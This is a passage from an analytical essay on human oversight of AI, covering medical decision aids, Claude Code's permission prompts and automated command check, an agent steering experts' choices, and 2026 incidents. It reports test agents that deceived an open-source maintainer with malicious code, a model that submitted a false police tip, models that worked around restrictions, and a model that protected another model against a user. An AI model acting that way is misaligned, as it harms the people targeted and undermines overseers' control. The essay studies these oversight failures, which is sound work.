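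The doctors probably did so much better than the people listening to heart sounds partly because the unsafe doses were extreme enough to recognise at a glance, much as Petrov could find five missiles implausible. It probably also helped that they had no time pressure and that the researchers had told them nobody had yet tested the AI in live use. They also stopped 29 per cent of the *safe* recommendations. At those rates, if every error counted equally, the doctors would improve on the AI alone only when more than about a quarter of its recommendations were unsafe. In practice, a doctor who rejects a safe dose usually gives another reasonable one, so stopping the unsafe doses may well be worth losing some safe ones.

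Judging first may still be worthwhile because it keeps physicians practising a skill they might otherwise lose. But it takes time, and these trials give little reason to rely on it as protection against a malfunction.

### Doubting themselves before the machine

Schlicker and colleagues report that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI, although the total declines were nearly identical. On five-point scales, confidence in the final answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unassisted answers had dropped significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Their confidence fell even though their unassisted answers were about as accurate as before.

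This finding is exploratory and may be partly statistical. Participants rated their trust only after every fifth sound, and these ratings varied much more between people than confidence ratings did, so a decline in trust was harder to detect.

Still, the participants' doubts make some sense. Suppose a physician expects to be right 75 per cent of the time and believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the two should disagree on about 27 per cent of cases, and the AI should be right in about 89 per cent of those disagreements, so deferring to it would be reasonable.

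When the AI breaks down completely, the same physician disagrees with it 75 per cent of the time. If both accuracy figures were correct, seven or more disagreements in a block of ten would happen only about once in 180 blocks. But a physician who was right only 25 per cent of the time would disagree with a working AI almost as often, 73 per cent of the time. Frequent disagreement is therefore strong evidence that either the physician or the AI is performing badly, but it doesn't show which. Participants had a high accuracy figure for the AI and none for themselves, and they were never told the right answers.

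Seeing patients' outcomes may not be enough to stop physicians from relying on a faulty AI, either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment, and physicians then saw which patients recovered. Recovery did not depend on the AI's classifications, but most physicians kept relying on them, even in an experiment where the treatment had no effect on any patient.

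A review called *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. But they may also reject good advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists' work, raises this possibility after finding that more experienced participants relied less on the AI. It also found that time pressure increased the AI's influence.

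### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight. Under the first, the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they must do no worse than the person alone.

| Block | AI alone | Person with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the person alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 81.5% | No | Apparently yes |
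| Second | 60% | above 60% | Yes | No |
| Third | 50% | above 50% | Yes | No |
| Last | 0% | 58.3% | Yes | No |

The "apparently" is there because Schlicker and colleagues list only the last three blocks as falling below unassisted performance. No block met both standards.

In the first block, when the AI mostly worked, participants made the results worse by rejecting correct recommendations. The AI made one mistake, and the average participant made almost two. Participants must have rejected between 9 per cent of the AI's correct recommendations, if they always followed its mistake, and about 21 per cent, if they always caught it.

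When the AI failed, participants did better than it did, but a coin toss would also have matched the AI in the third block and easily beaten it in the last. Comparing participants' results with how they would do alone is a more informative test of human backup, because a hospital that knew about the malfunction could switch the AI off. By that comparison, participants would have done better without the AI in three of the four blocks.

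Adding a person lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in the first block and raised it by 58.3 points in the last. By a rough calculation, if an AI were always in one of those two states, adding a person would raise average accuracy only if the AI were completely broken in more than about one case in eight. A person who recognised the breakdown and got the system switched off would be far more valuable, because that would protect every later patient as well.

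Other experiments have found people doing worse with a faulty aid than alone. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2003 study in which physicians reading electrocardiograms were far less accurate with wrong advice from the computer than with no advice. Sánchez reviews a more recent study of ten British breast-screening readers, whose median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. The researchers deliberately included many such cancers, so the study can't show how often this happens in practice.

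### Faulty advice from language models

A language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis, so its errors may be harder to spot than a wrong one-word label. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in two randomised trials with physicians who had AI training.

In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and about 70 per cent of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. One group got unmodified recommendations. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The group given the errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning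 and the other group scored 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. But the trial had no group without the AI, so we can't tell whether the physicians did worse than they would have done alone. All the physicians had also taken the course, so it may have helped somewhat.

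The second trial tested a way to reduce the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half also received a two-part nudge. They saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green traffic light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. The physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

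That is a useful improvement, and the traffic light probably accounts for most of it, although the trial did not test the two parts separately. A general accuracy figure does not help once a system has broken down, as the 96 per cent in the heart-sound trial shows. A traffic light can change with each case, so the physician can see where to look.

Besides encouraging people to think, it gives them a second source of information. This works only if the other models don't make the same mistake. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. Models could easily share real errors, for instance if they had all learned from the same outdated guideline. The light might then be green for a wrong diagnosis and make the physician more confident in it.

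Citations can lead physicians to abandon correct answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions before showing them a language model's answer with its sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when the physician was right and the model wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

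### Would a mistaken colleague do the same harm?

This may have little to do with AI. People generally take advice, and they make more mistakes when it is wrong. On this view, a physician misled by a broken AI is no more biased towards machines than one misled by a senior colleague or a misprinted textbook.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Do as AI say* by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021). They gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy under either label. Radiologists rated the advice worse when told an AI had produced it, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

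*Stuck on Suggestions*, by contrast, concludes that people may adopt an algorithm's advice more readily than a human's. In the intensive care simulation, a researcher playing a nurse tried to talk doctors out of their decisions and succeeded only 5 per cent of the time. That isn't a fair comparison, because the nurse had to follow a script and spoke after the doctors had made up their minds.

To settle the question, an experiment would have to give physicians the same wrong advice about the same patients, labelled at random as coming from an AI or from a colleague with the same track record. A third group would get no advice. Comparing wrong advice with no advice would measure the harm, and comparing the two labels would show how much of that harm is specific to AI. Gaube and colleagues varied the label but had no group without advice, while Schlicker and colleagues had unassisted answers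 but no human adviser.

To test for malfunctions as well, the experiment would need both advisers to start out reliable and then deteriorate at a point that varied between participants, while some participants kept a reliable adviser throughout. If physicians noticed a failing colleague just as late as a failing AI, the objection would hold for malfunctions too.

That would change the explanation more than the practical problem. A broken AI can mislead every physician who uses it on the same day, while a colleague who starts giving bad advice misleads only the few people who ask for it, and others in the department may notice. Comparing notes may not expose the AI's error, because the physicians it misled may all agree.

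## Claude Code: people approving an AI agent's commands

The physicians in the heart-sound trial had to judge 40 recommendations, but a programmer working with an AI agent may have to judge hundreds in a day. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer, for example to install a library or delete a folder. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. This made each user the human backup for an agent. Anthropic could count how often users approved these requests, and it also ran an experiment to measure how often people approve dangerous ones.

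### How the agent asks permission

The approval requests guard mostly against an agent that takes too much initiative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Another agent, after a login error, started searching the computer for other credentials. People sometimes reject an agent's finished code, but by then the commands it ran along the way have already taken effect.

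Someone who read every request carefully would stop many such actions. But the requests come so often that they lead to routine approval, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. On 14 August 2026 the company therefore made *auto mode* the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a second AI model answers most of the requests:

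1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. Most other actions go to the automated check. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the same model reasons about the action at length before it confirms or lifts the block.
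4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for each approval.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. A user who follows the agent's work on the screen sees the explanations and could be misled by them.

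The new arrangement also changes the user's role. Users previously saw nearly every risky action, but now they mostly see actions that the check has already stopped. They can therefore correct the check when it is too strict, but rarely when it is too lenient.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests; an earlier figure was 93 per cent. The company takes such a high rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of commands.

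About 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off altogether, so in those sessions there was no human review for the automated check to replace.

Users were much more critical of plans, which Claude Code can write before it starts work, and rejected 39 per cent of them. A plan arrives once, is written in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. Reviewing plans also fits how people divide the work with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it.

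The 39 per cent shows that people who approve commands out of habit can still read a plan and reject it. It doesn't measure how many bad plans they caught, since a user may reject a safe plan for a website because the menu is in the wrong place.

### One dangerous command per session

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also tested the automated check on the same commands.

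The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and the check blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported that the check alone blocked 800 and the person alone blocked 6. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

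People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate did not change. Some of that decline may be a selection effect, because testers who click through everything reach the fiftieth request sooner. Still, a decline is what one would expect from the vigilance experiments. For somebody on the two-hundredth request of the day, 5 per cent is probably a better estimate than 13.6 per cent.

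### What a person behind the check would add

Suppose a company already uses the automated check and is considering having a person approve everything it lets through. The check missed 116 commands and people block 13.6 per cent, so the person would catch about 16 of the missed commands if the failures were independent. This would require people to be just as good at spotting the commands the check missed as the ones it blocked.

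People blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the check would have missed, or about 5 per cent. Together, the person and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone.

Six is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 2 and 11 per cent. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the shortfall, because if the failures were independent, six or fewer would turn up less than once in 300 such experiments. This calculation treats every session as a separate test, so the result is less certain if the researchers reused a handful of dangerous commands. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that commands that look harmless to the check tend to look harmless to people too, which would be a mild form of shared failure.

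The 5 per cent is the right measure of what this backup adds because a backup makes a difference only when the first safeguard has failed. People's 13.6 per cent comes mostly from commands that the check would have stopped anyway. That figure would be relevant for an agent with no automated check, so how much a person adds depends on the other safeguards in place. The check does much better as a backup for the person, blocking 800 of the 910 commands that people approved (88 per cent).

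The same reasoning weakens another of Anthropic's results. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in material it would read, such as web pages. It ran 72 of these attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But with no check running, an average of 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had little room to improve on that.

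This small gain takes a lot of human work. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), a person behind the check would answer about 175,000 requests for each dangerous command they caught that the check had missed. At five seconds per request, that is about 240 hours of work. That would be absurd for a hobby website. It might be reasonable for a bank's payment system, but nobody could stay attentive for that long.

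### Familiar dangers in somebody else's project

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. The experiment is still worth considering because its basic counts are simple, but the set-up probably affected the results.

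The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose if a folder disappeared and no way of knowing which folders mattered. Some may have approved commands they would have refused on their own computers. But people who know someone is evaluating them are usually more careful, so the 13.6 per cent could be too high or too low for developers protecting their own work.

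The testers also lacked a real user's main advantage, which is knowing what they meant by a request. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave the check 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied and may not expect the agent to overwrite the change's history. The user knows whether the request covers that, but the check has to infer it.

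People do catch some of these actions. Anthropic collected the 52 partly from sessions in which an employee had refused one, but this also biases the set in people's favour. The company has since improved the check, so the 17 per cent figure may be out of date.

The experiment is a weaker guide to unforeseen failures, because the inserted commands were clearly dangerous and the check works from a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders. The check might miss much more than 11 per cent of harmful commands of a kind that nobody thought to list. People might be more useful against such commands, because they can recognise trouble without a rule for it. But only about one tester in seven stopped a clearly dangerous command, so it is hard to be optimistic that people would stop an obscure one.

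The check does have an advantage once somebody has found a new kind of failure, because its makers can correct it for every user at once. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, invented attacks to find such failures and gave Anthropic some that had got through. Anthropic adjusted the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Explaining a new danger to thousands of tired programmers would be slower and probably less effective.

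### Real sessions, and when to keep a person

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded any harm from 0 to 10, with 7 or more meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

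This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but it is less fair because users chose their own mode. Some return to manual approval when the work is risky. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every command himself when a session touches systems that customers depend on. If manual sessions involve such systems more often, they could contain more serious harm even if the people in them were more careful. The AI that graded the sessions might also overlook the same kinds of harm as the AI that checks the commands. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it isn't strong evidence for it.

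Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and recommends that people keep reviewing them. That seems right, because such changes are rare enough to read properly and the user knows beforehand that they matter, much as with a plan. Some users also want to approve what the agent sends to other people. An engineering manager at the health company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to others, and an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews every comment on a colleague's code before the agent sends it.

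The advice works only if the user can tell which sessions are high-stakes. During one long session at Anthropic, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. The check blocked the attempt, which would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors.

Reviewing everything agents produce is becoming impossible. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours interactively for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

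Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw a different lesson from the same difficulty in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that developers tell users to review and double-check but give them almost no means of doing so, and that the design of agents wears down the abilities people need for oversight. They want developers to take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Users rejected 3 per cent of commands but 39 per cent of plans, which gives the argument some support, since they evidently pay more attention to some kinds of question than others.

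### Experts who took the agent's side

When people have fewer commands to approve, they are left with larger questions, such as what to measure and what to recommend. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how independently experts answer these questions. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should extend an advisory programme to all its farms or end it.

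The analysis involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes one of them, which was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each decision, the researchers secretly flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

The experts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. They would reach 86 per cent if they let the agent decide in 72 per cent of cases and ignored it in the other 28 per cent, agreeing with it by chance in half of those ($0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86$).

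The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.069$). But its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the agent influenced the outcome mainly through choices that looked like technical details.

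Afterwards, more than half of the experts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated its arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) contrasts this kind of deference with the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter.

Both options were defensible every time, so none of this shows that the experts made mistakes. They may have found the agent's arguments convincing, and its help was valuable in other ways. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 6 per cent with it.

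The 86 per cent is also not a general rate of deference, because the study covered one task and a fairly small group, and hidden instructions had strengthened the agent's preferences. The management scholar Nicolai Foss raises these limits in an essay on the study, summarised in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026). But the agent had preferences even without those instructions, choosing the same combination of methods in 91 per cent of 123 simulated runs. Three departments that consulted it could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent confirmation, as the Patriot crews did when a second battery reported the same missile.

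The researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest case for both options or ask for the user's view first, 凤凰网 reports. Their own results cast doubt on asking first, because experts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Judging first did not protect the people listening to heart sounds either. Presenting both cases seems more promising, because it would at least show users that they have a choice.

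Research experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Expertise appeared to help more in a smaller study, Ma and colleagues' *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), where 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less of it so that they could break the task down and examine the agent's work. The two results are compatible because that test had solutions an expert could recognise as invalid, whereas the farming analysis offered only defensible options.

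## Shutting down AI agents: who decides, and on whose advice

Rejecting a command stops one action, but shutting an agent down stops everything it is doing, including useful work. Somebody has to notice that the agent has gone wrong, and somebody must have the authority to shut it down. When AI agents targeted real people during a British government test in July 2026, the people worst affected could not stop the agent involved, and the staff who could stop it learned of the problem from a software alert.

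### What people noticed and what software flagged

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities before the models are released to the public. In July its researchers were comparing two simulated computer networks in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. They ran seven models a total of 122 times. To test the limits of the models' abilities, they gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

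According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five isn't a clean failure rate, because some agents picked up material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not fully independent. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into accepting it.

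People caught that attack. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays a Reuters story, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. Accounts he took to be people disputed this, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and decided he had been right. The maintainer refused the code.

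Neither of them could end the agent's run. AISI could, but its staff didn't discover the unsanctioned activity, which had started on 25 July, until general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system on 28 July. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. They also suspended AISI's access to four models, two of which had taken none of the 19 actions.

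| What came to light | Who or what noticed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in an open-source project | A student | The maintainer refused it, which could not stop the agent |
| Unusual traffic from a test system | Security software | Staff investigated and ended all runs |
| The full list of 19 actions | Software that scanned the transcripts, and experts who read them | AISI contacted the people and organisations affected |

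The software detected something that AISI's own staff had missed for up to three days, but it only flagged some traffic. The staff worked out what the traffic meant and decided to stop everything. They could take such a drastic step because nobody depended on the agents' work, and if they were wrong, they would only have had to repeat a few tests.

AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The student, for example, was not part of any safety plan, like the off-duty pilot on the Lion Air flight that survived, and he wavered for a while. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), adds that the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of an outsider who tested its code. Still, the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

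Accounts differ on whether this failure was unforeseen. AISI had expected the agents to use the internet to download tools, but not to target people. It admits that it judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. Willison, a software developer, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring", and that a lack of monitoring was common to this incident and others from the same summer.

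It is also unclear whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic later assessed the model's behaviour as severe.

### Eighty-one days for a false tip

A week before the trouble at AISI began, another Claude model caused a much smaller incident that took far longer to come to light. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a false tip through a form on one of these pages, which belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder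 website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

Most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Ava Mitchell, 2026) says the company took more than two months to find out, so Anthropic probably told the police within about three weeks of discovering it. The tip did no known harm, because the site's records listed it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. Published accounts do not explain whether a filter or a person marked it. Either way, the protection came from outside the company, as it had with the malicious code.

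The most likely reason for the difference between three days and more than two months is that the July agent happened to produce strange traffic. Filling in a form on a public website looks like ordinary browsing. A side effect of the agent's behaviour triggered the alert at AISI, and it would be unwise to expect such a side effect every time.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases from the company's tests and internal use, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The company attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This is a reason to want someone or something other than Claude to be able to shut it down.

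There are too many transcripts for people to read, so software has to do the first search and people see what it selects. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an earlier search for cases in which a model had reached the open internet during tests. Reading all 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work.

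Anthropic has since moved some of the decisions to software too. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human, who decides only what to do after the agent has been stopped. This is much faster than AISI's hour, but it covers kinds of failure that somebody has already seen. It probably would not have caught the police tip, since that model was supposed to be using live websites. After the October findings, Anthropic took the simpler step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

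### The off-switch game

An off switch is only as good as the judgement of whoever controls it, and a simple game makes this precise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person.
- It can tell the person what it plans to do and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
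- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, which the robot doesn't know, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action of that value. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains the following by waiting:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Suppose a person judges perfectly, allowing a robot's action exactly when it is good. Waiting for that person's decision never makes the expected result worse, and it improves the result whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the person switches the robot off, it can infer that the action would have been harmful, so it has no reason to disable the switch, even when it is fairly confident that the action is good.

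In an invented example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. If the robot always goes ahead, the average value is $9 - 5 = 4$. A perfect judge blocks the bad actions and raises the average to 9, so $\Delta$ is 5.

Real people are not perfect judges. If a person allows a share $g$ of the good actions and a share $b$ of the bad ones, the average value is $9g - 5b$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model someone who often gets small matters wrong but rarely large ones, using

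$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means worse judgement. At $\beta = 10$ the person allows 73 per cent of the good actions and under 1 per cent of the bad ones, and the average is about 6.5. At $\beta = 40$ those shares are 56 and 22 per cent, and the average falls to about 3.9. That is slightly worse than having no switch, so a robot that cared only about the person's interests would rather not ask.

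A robot that is certain what an action is worth will let a person decide whether to switch it off only if that person never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. A more capable AI may also be more certain, and may consider people less competent by comparison. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

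The game is more useful for designing agents than for predicting how current ones will behave, because it assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person. An agent that works around restrictions to finish a task doesn't fit that assumption very well. In July, nothing interfered with the off switch. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack its systems.

### When another AI gives the advice

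The person in the game can see what the action is worth. Someone supervising agents that produce millions of transcripts usually can't, and has to depend on another AI to read them and recommend which agent to disable. That AI becomes a third player in the game, which makes the person's contribution less clear.

Suppose this adviser AI recognises half of the bad actions and never raises a false alarm. The person can't evaluate the actions independently and blocks whatever the adviser recommends blocking.

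| Who decides | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 4.0 |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 9.0 |
| A person who always follows the adviser | 100% | 50% | 6.5 |
| The adviser, connected directly to the switch | 100% | 50% | 6.5 |
| A person who follows half of the adviser's warnings, at random | 100% | 75% | 5.25 |
| A person who follows the adviser and also catches a fifth of what it misses | 100% | 40% | 7.0 |

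The person who follows the adviser raises the average from 4 to 6.5, but the adviser would achieve the same gain of 2.5 alone. The person therefore adds nothing, although the result looks like successful human backup. Being more independent doesn't help by itself, because someone who ignores half of the warnings without knowing which ones are wrong gives up half of the gain.

The person can add something only by having information that the adviser lacks. Catching a fifth of the missed actions would add 0.5, but a fifth may be optimistic. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that its automated check had missed, and at that rate the person would add about 0.13.

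An adviser that never raises false alarms is also unrealistic. Since a good action has an expected gain of 10 and a bad one an expected loss of 50, blocking an action is worthwhile here only if the chance that it is bad exceeds one in six. If the adviser wrongly flags 10 per cent of good actions, about 36 per cent of its warnings are right, and following them is still worthwhile. If it flags more than about 28 per cent of good actions, fewer than one warning in six is right, and the person would do better to ignore it. The person therefore has to know roughly how often the adviser is wrong. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not know this when they followed their system's recommendation with a minute or less to decide.

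A person can be more useful after the stop than before it. The adviser with 10 per cent false alarms averages 5.6 on its own. If it pauses every action it flags, and a person then reviews those actions without hurrying, restoring 80 per cent of the good ones and mistakenly restoring 10 per cent of the bad ones, the average rises to about 6.1. This time the improvement comes from the person. The arrangement works only if pausing does little harm. A coding job can usually wait a few hours, but an agent balancing an electricity grid has to keep working.

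The calculation treats each action separately, but disabling an agent affects every action it would have taken afterwards. In the example, an agent is worth 4 per action even without supervision, so the loss from wrongly disabling it grows the longer it stays off. A recommendation to disable an agent permanently therefore needs stronger evidence than one to pause it for an hour.

The adviser may share the other model's blind spots, so its failure to raise a concern would be weak evidence that the other model is safe. Research from 2026 suggests that a model may favour another model when asked to judge it, and Anthropic's case studies include a model protecting another against a user's instructions. An adviser could also recommend disabling a harmless agent because it misread one transcript. A person would probably find an absurd recommendation easier to reject than a plausible one, as with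 Petrov's five missiles.

There are still reasons to require a person's signature. Martin told Scientific American that people create agents and give them their tasks, "and so people have to take responsibility for that." But someone who signs recommendations they can't evaluate adds nothing to safety and becomes another moral crumple zone.

### How thin the evidence is

None of the 2026 incidents described here is a clear case of a person disabling one AI because another AI recommended it. At AISI, software raised an alert about network traffic, and people checked what the agent had been doing before they stopped it. Anthropic's classifier stops the agent directly rather than recommending that a person do so. The Patriot operators did act on a machine's recommendation, but it concerned an aircraft rather than an AI.

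The student comes closest, because he used one AI to help judge code that another had written. Both were Anthropic models, so a shared blind spot could have misled him. But he had suspected the code before he consulted Claude, and he had also run it himself, which gave him evidence that didn't depend on either model. It is hard to tell how much Claude helped. It may mainly have restored his confidence after two strangers had told him he was wrong, which has some value. He then rejected the code, which is much easier than shutting down a system that other people rely on.

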